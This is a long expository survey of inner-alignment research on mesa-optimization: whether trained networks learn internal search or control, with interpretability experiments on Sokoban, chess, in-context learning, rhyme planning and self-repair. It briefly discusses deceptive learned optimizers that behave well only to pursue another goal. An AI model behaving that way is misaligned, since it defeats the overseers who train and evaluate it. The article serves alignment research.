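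Shah thought deep learning was too slow to learn every task separately, so if it ever produced a system as general as a human, it must have done so by creating a new optimizing AI. A commenter asked about a giant model that had learned to predict data, with a hand-written interface that consults it to carry out requests. Together they might match a human at a huge range of tasks, though neither could alone. Shah replied that he meant the whole system. He agreed that it doesn't fit the 2019 definition of mesa-optimization, which he dislikes. He usually uses the term more loosely, to mean that running the model carries out a computation that does "reasoning".

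### Why diverse tasks might favor search

Hubinger and colleagues had made a related argument with a small mathematical model. In the model, an environment has N different instances, such as N kinds of puzzle, and each needs a completely different way of acting. Training can apply P bits of optimization in total. It can use them to tune the network separately for each instance, or to produce a network that does some of the optimizing itself when it is given an instance. Let x be the number of bits the network can apply at that point, and f(x) the number training must use to give it that ability.

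Training then has P − f(x) bits left for tuning and must divide them among N instances. But the network can apply all of its x bits to whichever instance it faces. The total for each instance is therefore

(P − f(x))/N + x

and the model assumes that training picks the x that makes this as large as possible, without spending more than P.

The paper doesn't specify f, so this example uses P = 10,000 and f(x) = x². An extra bit of x adds 1 to the total but removes about 2x/N bits of tuning. The two effects balance at x = N/2.

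| Instances (N) | Best x | Tuning for each instance | Total bits | Total with no search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 997.5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 75 | 125 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 10 |

For 1,000 instances, the best x would be 500 if training had enough bits. But that would take 250,000 bits and training has only 10,000, so x stops at 100, where f(x) uses all of them. The network itself then does all the optimizing, whereas with 10 instances its own optimizing adds very little.

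The gradual change comes from the choice of f. If each bit of x instead required a flat 100 bits of training, x should be zero when N is below 100 and as large as possible when N is above it. A search algorithm may also be useless until most of it is in place, which would add a fixed amount to f. If x stays at zero for the first 2,000 bits, and f(x) = x² after that, the best searching network for 10 instances gets 802.5 bits, well below the 1,000 it would get from tuning alone. Gradient descent improves a network in small steps, so it may never find an excellent algorithm if the half-finished versions perform badly. Hubinger and colleagues call this difficulty "reachability".

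Hubinger and colleagues call their model a toy with questionable assumptions, including that f(x) doesn't depend on the environment. A commenter on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* called this "blatantly false", because a good searcher needs knowledge of the problem it is solving. For example, finding the longest path through a network of points is hard in general, but easy if every connection has a direction and no path loops back. Hubinger and colleagues replied that f would vary somewhat, but that environments would differ more in how much optimization they need than in how hard it is to optimize at all.

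The assumption that every instance needs a completely different policy seems more damaging. Another commenter noticed that it fails for GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model that handles many tasks with the same policy of predicting text. If half of the tuning for any instance is equally useful for all the others, then for 1,000 instances, tuning alone provides about 5,005 bits each instead of 10, and the best x falls from 100 to about 1. So the amount the tasks have in common matters more than the number of tasks.

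Board games seemed to support the argument. Hubinger and colleagues pointed out that the best programs for chess, Go and shogi, such as DeepMind's AlphaZero, combine learned heuristics with a tree search that engineers wrote by hand. One of the paper's authors believed that AlphaZero without its search still plays at about the level of an International Master, but not better than the best humans, and suspected that its network already does some searching internally. The commenter who had attacked f(x) expected that a large enough bundle of heuristics would play chess well without search, and took OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, a program for the strategy game StarCraft, as signs that training can produce most of the skill even in complicated games.

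Somebody replied with a game that seems to leave no room for heuristics. On each turn, a player adds A or B to a string of characters, and the computer replaces the result with its SHA-256 hash, a fixed-length string that changes unpredictably with any change to the input. The player wins if the first bit is 1 after ten turns. A network could memorize the answers for one starting string, since there are only 1,024 ways to play from it, but memorization is hopeless if the starting string is random. A program that can compute the hash needs about two tries on average, because half of all sequences win. The commenter accepted the example and limited the claim to "realistic" tasks, but didn't know how to define those.

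The formula does not require the network to get its x bits by comparing options. Suppose a factory makes heaters for 1,000 rooms with different outside temperatures. It could set a separate fixed output for each heater, or fit every heater with a thermostat that follows the same rule. A thermostat adjusts to its room, as a searcher would, and is cheap to build. The argument therefore favors any system that can use information about its situation at run time, including one that steers by feedback. Hubinger and colleagues describe plants as having simple policies because evolution had to spread its optimization over so many situations. Flint's example of a tree that grows back from a stump suggests that such policies can still cope with severe damage.

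### Short programs and small circuits

Training might also produce a learned searcher because a searcher can be short. Suppose training always presents the same maze, with 10,000 junctions and two ways to go at each. A list of turns takes up to 10,000 bits, whereas a program that finds a path through any maze may need only a few thousand. If training is biased toward short descriptions, it may produce the general program even though there is only one maze to solve. Hubinger and colleagues call this compression. They don't expect it to help a classifier trained on random labels, because those labels have no pattern that a shorter program could use.

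Compression also favors controllers. "Keep your left hand on the wall" is much shorter than a list of 10,000 turns, and it gets a walker from the entrance to the exit of any maze whose walls all connect to the outer one. The walker never compares two routes. A short replacement for a long list of responses may or may not search, and the compression argument gives no general reason to expect that it will.

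A preference for speed might work against search, because a searcher does its work after it receives a problem, while looking up an answer in a table takes little time. Hubinger and colleagues therefore offered a "speculative conjecture" that neither the smallest nor the shallowest Boolean circuit that solves a problem can be a mesa-optimizer. A Boolean circuit is a network of gates that each do a simple logical operation such as AND. Its size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest chain of gates from input to output.

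The part about depth is easier to believe, because a circuit can check all its stored cases at the same time. But storing a good move for every chess position would take vastly more gates than working the moves out, so the smallest circuit for chess may well search. Hubinger later argued that if search is the smallest solution to some task, one can construct another task whose smallest solution is deceptive, meaning it behaves well only to achieve something else. Even if the conjecture were true, it would do little to exclude controllers, because a circuit that switches on a heater when one number is below another is already about as small as it could be.

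### Whether gradient descent selects for search

*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, a forum post from August 2022, disputes the compression argument. Human programmers like short programs because they save them time. Search programs are often the shortest. The post's extreme example is bogosort, which shuffles a list until it happens to be in order, and so needs very little code but takes an extremely long time to run.

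Gradient descent adjusts a computation of fixed size, which the post imagines as at most 50 steps in a row, with 100 million multiplications and additions in each and 100 kilobytes of working memory. Making the program shorter saves nothing, because the network uses all of its layers anyway. But any computation it uses to compare candidates can't be used to improve its direct responses. The post concludes that learned search is much less likely than people had assumed, except in settings such as random mazes, where there are few patterns to exploit. Evolution may be a poor guide here, because it has to encode everything in a limited amount of DNA, which favors short descriptions.

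One reply gave a different reason to expect a preference for simplicity. Simple behaviours may take up more of the space of possible weights, so gradient descent from a random starting point would tend to find them. The post's author countered with a model that is just a square table of numbers. A random table almost never has a description shorter than itself, so there is practically no pull towards tables with short descriptions. He thought gradient descent tends to produce small weights, which is a different kind of simplicity. Neither side had measured this for a large network.

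Wentworth disagreed about what the argument had to exclude. By search, he meant general-purpose problem-solving, and he considered listing and testing options a "wildly inefficient" way to do it. People spend most of their effort on smaller problems and analogies. The author called that "not very search-like", and didn't count algebraic methods like that of the third theatre program as search. He thought an infinitely efficient search would be the same as perfect control, because it would never consider a bad option. He and Wentworth could both be right if training produces general problem-solvers that consider very few options.

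The limit of 50 steps also depends on the boundary. If a model with 50 layers writes 1,000 tokens before it answers, it can take 50,000 steps in a row, and it can write down a plan, reject it and try another. OpenAI's o-series models, which came out after the post, work through problems this way. They make the claim about a single forward pass less important, though they don't refute it. A programmer who found no search in one pass couldn't rule out that the model searches over the many passes it takes to answer a question.

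### Learned controllers

*Selection vs Control* left open whether gradient descent selects for control. In a follow-up, *Mesa-Search vs Mesa-Control* (2020), Demski asked what follows if training produces controllers. He calls the two kinds of learned system mesa-searchers and mesa-controllers. He saw some reasons to focus on searchers. They could model the world, including the process that trains them, and plan around it. They may also be easier to rule out in theory, if a fast enough table of answers can always replace a search.

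Demski became worried about controllers because of a report of networks that kept improving at a task after training had stopped. Researchers had used reinforcement learning to train a recurrent network on many problems, each like a row of slot machines with different payouts. After training, the network could try several machines in a new row and then keep to a good one. Its weights were frozen, so it had to store what it learned in its activations. Demski thought a network that learns this way could adapt to new situations and produce "novel, clever behavior" without searching through plans.

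A commenter had suggested a simple rule that would look much the same. Nine times out of ten, the rule chooses the machine that gave the highest reward in the last ten steps, and otherwise it chooses at random. If somebody swaps the payouts of two machines, the rule will eventually find the better one again. It passes the tests based on results, feedback and convergence. It also picks the largest of a few remembered numbers, which is about as much search as an image classifier does.

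Demski described how ordinary prediction could turn into something like learning. Suppose a model predicts the weather in a place where rain usually comes in long spells. Each rainy day raises the probability it gives to rain tomorrow, so it seems to learn from the examples, although it is only using a fact about the climate that it picked up in training. If the patterns keep changing, the model has to recognize more and more of them, and at some point it may be easier to have a general way of learning. He wasn't sure whether GPT-3 had one. When it sees a few sums and then does another, it may be learning arithmetic, or it may just be recognizing that the text is about arithmetic and using what it picked up in training.

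Shah was not surprised by the slot-machine result, since any good policy has to base its actions on what has happened so far, just as a Pong player has to watch the ball. He saw almost no evidence of search in the result, but he couldn't imagine an intelligent system produced by reinforcement learning that didn't learn in this sense while it ran. Demski largely agreed about the experiment, but said the discussion had still made him expect misaligned learned systems to be more common, where he had previously thought of them as a freak event.

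His later post, *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, argues that equally effective searchers and controllers are equally concerning, since their consequences are the same. It also gives the best reason to think that controllers won't be as effective as searchers at pursuing the wrong objective. A searcher can work out how to pursue an objective that training never rewarded, but it is unclear why a network would memorize excellent strategies for one.

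Barnett's network got a lot of practice at collecting keys because they helped it earn reward in training, and it can go on collecting them in a maze where they are of little use. This suggests that a controller of this kind would be limited to objectives that were useful during training. A network trained on a wide range of tasks will have practised many of these, perhaps including getting money, passwords or computing time.

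## Experiments that look for search inside trained networks

To show that a network meets the 2019 definition, researchers have to find the options, the search and the objective inside it, and show that the search affects its behaviour. Since 2024 they have found good evidence that a few networks contain plans that affect their behaviour. There is less evidence that these networks compare plans, and less still that they contain an explicit objective.

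### Plans in a network that plays Sokoban

In the puzzle Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a small grid until each one is on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. In 2019 Guez and colleagues introduced the DRC, a recurrent network that plays Sokoban well. Each of its three layers has 32 channels, and each channel holds one number for every square of the board. The network updates these numbers three times before every move. Guez and colleagues trained it by model-free reinforcement learning, without giving it a model of the game or a planning algorithm. It solved more puzzles when it had extra time before its first move, which looked like planning but could have had another cause.

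In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for the plan itself in the network's activations. They trained probes to predict, from the activations at a single square, whether the network would later push a box off that square and in which direction. Other probes predicted from which side the player would next step onto the square. Each probe had only 160 parameters, far too few to solve a puzzle. As a control, they trained similar probes on the board instead of the activations, and these did much worse. When they drew the predictions for a whole board as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

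The researchers then edited the plan. They built 200 levels in which the player could take a short or a long route, and 200 in which a box could be pushed along a short or a long route. Without edits, the network takes the short route. They changed the activations so that the probes would output "never" along the short route and the right direction at the start of the long one. They counted an edit as successful if the network then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made edits of similar size using random, untrained probes.

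| Successful edits | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's route, trained probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Player's route, random probes | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random probes | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Edits made with random probes worked surprisingly often, and their success varied widely from probe to probe, so the high success rates for the player's route overstate how precisely the edits worked. The result is clearest for boxes in the third layer, where trained probes succeeded about twenty times as often as random ones.

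These levels were simple and made by hand. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) used standard difficult levels instead. Their edits changed a box's next push as intended in 49% of cases. The figure rises to 82% if success only requires that the network could be steered in at least one of the three other directions without getting the box stuck. Edits to the player's own route succeeded in only 7% of cases, or 21% by the looser measure, although a probe could predict that route fairly well. The plan therefore seems to consist mostly of box movements, with the player's steps following from them. The box probe predicted more than 90% of pushes 50 steps before they happened.

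### What extra time adds

Bush and colleagues made the network wait for five steps, which gave it 15 more updates. Over those updates, the plan they read from its activations came to match its later behaviour more closely. They also tested copies of the network saved at intervals during training, and the copies that benefited from extra time were the ones whose plans the probes could read well.

Taufeeque and colleagues found that six waiting steps raised the network's success rate by 4.7%. In the levels that it solved only with this delay, the network without the delay had put its first box on a target about four steps too early, apparently following a plan that was good for that box but bad for the rest.

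The network also delays without prompting, sometimes walking in a circle back to where it was without touching a box, although each step reduces its reward by 0.1. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 such cycles, most of which began in the first five steps of a level. At the start of a cycle, the plan matched later behaviour less well than at the same point in other games, scoring 51 against 68 on a scale of 0 to 100. It then improved by 0.96 points a step, compared with 0.60 at matching moments outside cycles. Making the network wait six steps at the beginning of a level removed about three quarters of the early cycles. The researchers also trained versions that could stand still for a smaller penalty, and these replaced some of the walking with standing. Training seems to have favoured the delay because it gives the network time to improve its plan.

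We would expect this from a search, but also from a process that holds one plan and keeps improving it, as the theatre's gradient-ascent program does with its price. Taufeeque and colleagues defined search more narrowly, as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and picking the one with the highest value. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not do this. They could not find the value of a plan with a probe, and extra time did not help more on puzzles where A*, a standard search algorithm, has to examine more positions.

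### Two routes in competition

A year later, a largely overlapping group read the same network's weights and reached a different conclusion. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that the network stores its plan in individual channels, which can be read without a probe. For example, if the "down" channel is active at some square, a box on that square will move down. They counted 59 of these path channels among the network's 96. When they stopped the path channels from carrying information from one step to the next, the solve rate fell by 58%. It fell by 11% when they did the same to the other 37 channels, and by 41% when they did it to 37 randomly chosen path channels, so the number of channels doesn't explain the difference between path channels and the others.

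The weights between these channels build the plan in stages. Some respond to a box or a target and activate the squares next to it. Others extend each piece of route one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, with a bias toward straight lines. When a piece of route runs into a wall, negative activation from the wall spreads back along it and erases it, which leaves room for another route. If two routes would push the same box in different directions, the channels for those directions suppress each other until only one stays active.

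To test the last stage, the researchers built a level with two equally good routes from a box to its target, one going down and then right, the other right and then down. Both routes were active at first, but within two steps the slightly stronger one had shut off the other. When the researchers removed the weights connecting the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active. Of these experiments, this one gives the most direct evidence that a network represents more than one option and has a mechanism for choosing between them.

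Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that agentic mesa-optimizers exist and that this network is one. They give strong evidence that the network represents options and chooses among them, but weaker evidence that it has an objective. The reward in training falls with every step, so a good objective would measure the length of a route, which the path channels don't record. The network favors short routes because the pieces growing from the box and the target meet sooner. If each end grows by two squares per update, a 12-square route is complete after three updates and a 20-square route after five, by which time the network has settled on the shorter one. The researchers exploited this mechanism to make the network choose the longer of two routes.

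So the network represents where the targets are and marks walls as bad, but its preference for short routes is built into the timing of the process. Whether that counts as an objective "explicitly represented within the system" depends on how much of the objective must be explicit. Gradient descent on (x² − 2)² also needs only the function's slope, not its value, and Hubinger and colleagues count gradient descent as an optimizer. It would be odd to exclude the Sokoban network for this reason alone. The 2024 conclusion can also stand as worded, because neither study found a number for the predicted value of a whole plan.

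The DRC is unusually well suited to this kind of planning because its activations are laid out like the board and it updates them repeatedly before each move. The 2025 group found the same mechanisms in four other training runs. Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in a network with a different architecture and in a small version of Pac-Man. They leave open whether an ordinary network would learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

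### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program built like AlphaZero, with a neural network that suggests moves and a hand-written tree search that explores them. To study what the network has learned, researchers switch off the tree search and play the move the network ranks highest, which takes a single forward pass. The network alone still reaches a rating of over 2600 on the chess site Lichess. It was trained on the results of tree searches, so training strongly favored predicting what a search would find.

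*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) tests a chess-playing network on puzzles with one winning line. In one puzzle, White gives up a knight on g6, Black's pawn has to take it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The checkmate is the third move, counting each player's turn as one move. The network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could check whether the activations for h4 affect the network's decision to play the knight to g6.

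Jenner and colleagues used activation patching. They ran the network on two boards and copied some activations from one run into the other. The second board had a small change, such as a missing piece, that made the winning move a bad one. They chose changes that hardly affected a weaker chess network, so that the changes could not be spotted with simple rules of thumb. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands reduced the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. For comparison, they took the largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares that had no special role, and these largest effects averaged 0.55.

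The researchers also traced how the information travels. In a transformer, attention heads copy information between positions, which in this network are squares. One head in layer 12 often copied information from the third move's square to the first move's. The strength of that connection is a single number, and setting it to zero reduced the log-odds of the correct move by at least 1.5 in more than a tenth of the puzzles. Removing the head's 4,095 other connections together usually had a much smaller effect. A probe predicted where the third move would land with 92% accuracy, while the same probe on an untrained copy of the network reached 15%.

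The network represents a later move and uses it to choose the current one, at least in these positions. That meets the condition for a plan that affects the output. It doesn't show that the network compares this line with others, which Jenner and colleagues would call search and say they didn't test for. A person who has seen the pattern before can also know that a knight sacrifice on g6 goes with a rook on h4 without working through the moves.

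### Several lines of play

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) followed the winning line further and found traces of the fifth move and faint traces of the seventh. He also collected 609 puzzles in which the network gave roughly equal probability to two good lines. Patching the square of the third move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other. Cruz takes this as evidence that the network considers both lines.

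A comparison would produce this result, but it may be a very simple one. The network gives every legal move a score and turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Lowering one move's score therefore raises the probabilities of the others, even if the network computed each score independently. Cruz's experiment shows that the future of each line contributes to that line's own score, but not whether the lines interact before the scores are turned into probabilities.

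More recent work suggests that a network's computations for different candidate moves interact little. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, replaced the parts of a newer Leela network with approximations made of simpler features, many of which correspond to chess ideas such as a threatened queen. For each candidate move, they traced which features affected its probability. They report that the pathways for different moves run largely in parallel and gradually concentrate on the squares where each move begins and ends. In one position, White can give checkmate at once with the queen, but the network gave that move a probability of 29% and a pawn capture 36%. Lin and colleagues traced the checkmate's lower probability to features that put too much weight on defending.

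These experiments suggest that Leela's network scores many moves at once, that the scores partly reflect what would happen later, and that it picks the move with the highest score. This goes beyond an image classifier, whose scores don't depend on what each label would lead to. But nobody has found a mechanism in Leela's network by which one line of play suppresses or replaces another, as happens in the Sokoban network. The definition allows both networks, since it doesn't require the options to interact before the choice. Cruz acknowledges that he can't tell true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

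### Solutions that don't reach the output

Training can produce a chess network that does something close to searching and then ignoring the result. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move that Leela's network would play if it stopped after each layer. In many puzzles, the winning move ranked first in some middle layer but no longer did by the end. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles", including only positions where the network could play the rest of the winning line correctly once someone had made the first move for it.

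Sandmann and colleagues repeated Jenner and colleagues' experiments on these positions and found much the same look-ahead. The third move's square still had an unusually large effect, and a probe predicted that move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles that the network solves. The correct move in a forgotten puzzle usually gave check or captured something, but in two thirds of cases the network preferred a quiet move. Of the winning lines, 87% involved a sacrifice.

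The researchers suspected that the last layers favour safe play. To test this, they altered the activations in a late layer so that the network would put less weight on the opponent's threats. It then solved 72% of the forgotten puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the network solved 519 more with the same change but failed 129 that it had solved before, so caution is sometimes right. Edits in random directions helped much less.

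The training objective doesn't explain the caution. On the forgotten puzzles, the training procedure's own tree search gave an average of 93% of its weight to the correct move. These positions are rare, and the network seems to have carried over a preference that works in ordinary games. The last layer usually improves the network's play, and a version that stops one layer early is about 600 rating points weaker.

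This complicates the idea of a mesa-objective, the criterion by which a system chooses its outputs. If Leela's criterion were simply the goal of its look-ahead, that criterion would be checkmate, but in a forgotten puzzle Leela finds a checkmate and plays a different move. Its actual criterion combines the look-ahead with a preference for safe moves. Filan's programmer could therefore find a search in her controller, correctly identify what the search is for, and still predict the wrong action.

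### Gradient descent on examples in a prompt

Some researchers have looked for a different kind of internal optimization, in which a network fits a small model to the examples it has just read. A language model can learn a task from a few examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed. In 2022 von Oswald and colleagues proposed that transformers do this by running gradient descent in their activations.

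The idea rests on a piece of algebra. Suppose a prompt pairs 1 with 2 and 2 with 4, and asks what goes with 3. Take an inner model that predicts y = wx, with w starting at 0. Half the sum of its squared errors on the examples is

½(w − 2)² + ½(2w − 4)²

At w = 0 the slope of this is −2 − 8 = −10, so one step of gradient descent with a step size of 0.2 moves w to 2. The prediction for 3 is then 6. We get the same answer without mentioning w:

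0.2 × [2 × (1 × 3) + 4 × (2 × 3)] = 0.2 × 30 = 6

Here we multiply each example's input by the new input and use the result to decide how much that example's answer counts. An attention layer does the same if we leave out the normalizing step that most transformers have. It compares the current item with earlier ones and adds up their contents, weighted by how well they match. A layer with suitable weights can therefore perform a step of gradient descent, and a stack of layers can perform several.

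In 2023 von Oswald and colleagues extended the idea to transformers trained to predict sequences. Researchers still dispute whether ordinary language models work this way. Jenner and colleagues point out that the work on learned optimization they knew of used simple, artificial tasks and networks trained for the purpose. Ordinary text doesn't come as pairs of numbers, and, as Demski noted about GPT-3, a model may only be recognizing a task that it learned in training. Reordering the examples in a prompt also tests the hypothesis. The sum above is the same in any order, but language models often answer differently when the order changes. Defenders could reply that the model takes the examples one by one and gives later ones more weight. They may be right, but the hypothesis predicts less as we allow more versions of gradient descent.

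Even where the algebra fits exactly, it isn't obvious that the network is searching. With a step size of 0.2, the inner model in the example reaches the best possible w in a single step, much as the theatre program did when its first guess cancelled out. The second formula contains no guess, error or slope. The network performs the same multiplications whether we describe them as gradient descent on a model or as an average of earlier answers weighted by similarity. Taufeeque and colleagues accept that such a transformer would be mesa-optimizing the regression error, but don't regard this as agentic behaviour.

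Engineers have since built inner optimization directly into networks. *MesaNet* (2025) describes a network that models text and other sequences. Its "Mesa layer" fits a small inner model to what the network has read so far, using the conjugate gradient method, a standard procedure that approaches the best fit in a series of improving steps. Researchers don't need a probe to establish that this network contains an optimizer, because the layer searches for the inner model settings that minimize an error the designers chose. Training determines which quantities the inner model relates to each other. *MesaNet* therefore clearly fits the 2019 definition, but it is a poor example of the danger that Hubinger and colleagues described, since its designers put the search there on purpose.

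### Rhymes chosen in advance

The best-known evidence of planning in ordinary language models comes from poetry. Researchers at Anthropic, led by Jack Lindsey, reported in 2025 that their model Claude 3.5 Haiku selects a rhyming word before it writes the line that ends with it. They found the evidence at the line break, after the model had finished the first line and before it had written any of the second.

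Other models seem to work differently. *Where's the Plan?* studied rhyming couplets in three families of open-weight models. In all three, probes could read information about the coming rhyme at the line break, and did so better in larger models. But patching the activations there showed that most of the models didn't use this information. Every Qwen3 model up to 32 billion parameters and every Llama-3 model up to 70 billion kept relying on the last word of the first line. They seem to attend to that word as they write. *Where's the Plan?* cites a steering experiment with a similar result for most open models of up to 30 billion parameters.

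Hanna and Ameisen conclude from their own tests that "latent planning emerges with scale", which is also the title of their paper. The couplet results partly support this, since larger models hold more information about the rhyme, but a model with 70 billion parameters still didn't use that information. Whether a model plans may depend on its task and training as well as its size.

A model that chooses a rhyme early is planning, but to search, it would also have to consider alternatives. *Before the Choice* (2026) discusses a finding by Ustaomeroglu and colleagues that language models' activations retain information about correct continuations that the models don't write. *Before the Choice* gives several possible explanations for this. Suppose a prompt describes some roads, the model writes out one route, and a probe finds another valid route in its activations. The model may have worked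 out both routes and compared them. Its activations may instead contain a map from which any route can be recovered, even though the model followed only one. Or the probe itself may have learned to find routes.

Researchers can guard against the last possibility by using very small probes and by training some on the raw input, as Bush and colleagues did. Distinguishing a map from a comparison is harder. In the Sokoban experiment, researchers did this by removing the weights through which two routes compete and finding that both routes remained. The equivalent for a poem would be to disable some mechanism in a language model and find that the model retains two rhymes until the end of the line.

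### What a negative result would look like

Failing to find search in a network does not show that there is none. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for the value of competing plans in a network, didn't find it, and said they had little confidence in the negative result. The network did contain a mechanism that chooses between routes, but in a form their probe couldn't detect. Cruz notes that patching can also miss an effect that many components share, because changing any one of them makes little difference.

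A wrong answer also doesn't rule out search, as the forgotten puzzles show. Good performance without extra computing time doesn't rule it out either, because a network may run its whole search in one pass.

A convincing negative result would explain what the network does instead of searching. Sandmann and colleagues mention a study by Nikankin and colleagues (2025), who found that networks can do arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb rather than a general method. If such rules account for nearly all of a network's answers, and removing them destroys its ability, a hidden search can be contributing little. Trying the same tools on a network known to search, such as one with a built-in tree search, would also help. If the tools find no search there, then finding none in another network is only weak evidence that it doesn't search.

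Such an explanation is so far practical only for small networks. The Sokoban network has 1.29 million parameters, and after several studies Taufeeque and colleagues still describe it as partially understood, with 21 of its 96 channels unlabelled. Current language models are thousands of times larger. In Sokoban and chess, researchers could also reasonably guess that a plan would be stored on the squares it passes through, but the designers of language models can't say in advance what an option would look like in the activations.

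For the same reason, we can't use these results to estimate how many trained networks search. The researchers chose networks that already seemed to plan, and games in which planning is useful. They also chose which positions to test. Jenner and colleagues, for example, started with 900,000 puzzles and kept 22,500 by removing those that a weaker network could solve and those that Leela couldn't. They don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position, and a quiet position may need only a rule of thumb. So even for a single network, the number of optimizers may depend on the input.

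## Experiments that disturb trained networks to see whether they recover

If someone pauses the square-root program and overwrites its guess, the program still finds a root. Researchers can similarly disturb a trained network by overwriting its activations partway through a forward pass, changing text it has already written, or changing the environment it acts in. The weights usually stay the same, as the program's code did.

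A network has few steps in which to recover during a forward pass. The square-root program needs 43 steps to halve a small error and can run for any number of steps, but a 32-layer network has at most 31 layers left after the first. Activations also have no obviously correct value to return to, so researchers usually run the network twice on the same input, disturb one run, and measure how much the two differ afterwards. If the difference shrinks, the disturbed run is returning toward the activations of the undisturbed run. Those activations are different for every input, so this kind of recovery is evidence of stability but not yet of the single small target set that Flint's definition requires.

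### Removing part of a network

In a transformer, each layer reads a list of numbers, the residual stream, and adds its own output to it, so the stream is a running sum. After the last layer, the network converts the stream into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested a 7-billion-parameter language model on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced one layer's output at a time with outputs the same layer gave on other prompts, then compared how much the layer had directly added to the favoured token's logit with how much that logit fell. In the middle of the network, changes in later layers made up for about 70% of the lost contribution.

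Some of the compensation came from a later attention layer that increased its contribution. The rest came from later blocks of ordinary units, which lowered the favoured token's logit less than before. The developers had not used dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and so encourages spare capacity. McGrath and colleagues conjectured that gradient descent might sometimes break parts of a network by accident, with the same effect as dropout.

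In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single attention heads from several models and measured the effect on up to a million tokens of ordinary text. The later layers usually compensated for only part of what was lost, and the amount varied widely from token to token. Sometimes they overcompensated, leaving the correct token with a higher logit than before.

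Some of this repair happens because a network divides the residual stream by the stream's overall size before computing its logits. Suppose the stream is (4, 3), whose length is 5, and the correct token's logit is the first number divided by the length, or 0.8. If we remove a head that supplied 1 of the 4, the stream becomes (3, 3), its length falls to 4.24 and the logit falls to 0.71. With the old divisor, the logit would have fallen to 0.6, so the smaller divisor makes up for more than half of the loss, although nothing in the network detected it. Rushing and Nanda estimated that this effect explains up to about 30% of self-repair on average. They had first assumed that models repaired themselves intentionally, but came to think that many cases might be side effects of forcing a network into states that no input would produce.

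### A target or just redundancy?

Suppose one component adds 1 to a logit and a later component subtracts 0.7 times what the first adds. Together they add 0.3. If we remove the first, the second has nothing to subtract, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1, and we measure 70% repair. But the second component has no information about the right answer, and it would subtract the same fraction of the first component's output if that output were wrong.

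Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair generally works like this. They studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which had to judge whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed in one detail. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the verdict. Instead of deleting these neurons, the researchers changed their signal gradually. At a setting of λ = 1 the signal was normal, at 0 it carried no information about the verdict, and at −1 it was the signal for the opposite verdict. They found that a later component's contribution to the right verdict was close to a straight line:

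contribution = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the component contributes when λ is 0, and γ is how strongly it responds to the signal. Lines fitted at three settings of λ predicted the component's contribution at two new settings in between, with a typical error of 9% of the component's range. Of 81 components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. These components were already counteracting the signal in the undamaged network, and stopped when it was removed. The contribution of a backup that switched on only in an emergency would have stayed flat as the signal was reduced, then risen. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the changes, much less than in Rushing and Nanda's experiments.

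A straight line doesn't rule out a target, since the thermostat's heating also changes in a straight line with the error. The value the component pushes towards matters more. If "own" is 0 and γ is −0.5, the component takes 0.5 away from the right verdict when the signal is normal and adds 0.5 when the signal is reversed, so it always pushes towards no verdict at all. The examples that Ahmad and colleagues plot do roughly this, opposing the right verdict in the undamaged network and supporting it only after a large enough change. This is more like the walls of the room, which pull the temperature towards the outside temperature, than like a heater set to the right temperature.

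We can also test whether a backup responds to the damage or to the loss of particular parts. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes a method for finding backup heads that take over when three other heads are missing. The control used 16 other groups of three heads, chosen from 5,000 random groups because removing them caused the damage most similar to removing the original three. A real backup ranked above another head about 94% of the time when the original group was removed, but only 40% of the time, slightly worse than chance, when the matched groups were. These backups seem to respond only when particular heads are missing, whereas a thermostat would warm the room whichever window was open. They provide redundancy, as a spare thermostat would if it switched on when the first one failed.

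These results cover narrow tasks. Rushing and Nanda discuss another possible explanation that would fit Flint's definition better, in which each layer receives a rough guess at the final answer and reduces the remaining error. If so, any later layer that can do an unfinished job would do it. In one test, they gave backup heads the input that the main heads normally receive, and the backups began to do the main heads' job. However, heads with basic jobs, such as looking at the previous token, don't seem to have backups.

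### Moving the residual stream

In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) changed the residual stream without removing anything. They recorded it after the first layer for two prompts, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words with "in" in place of "very". They then changed the first recording into the second in 50 small steps, running the later layers at each step.

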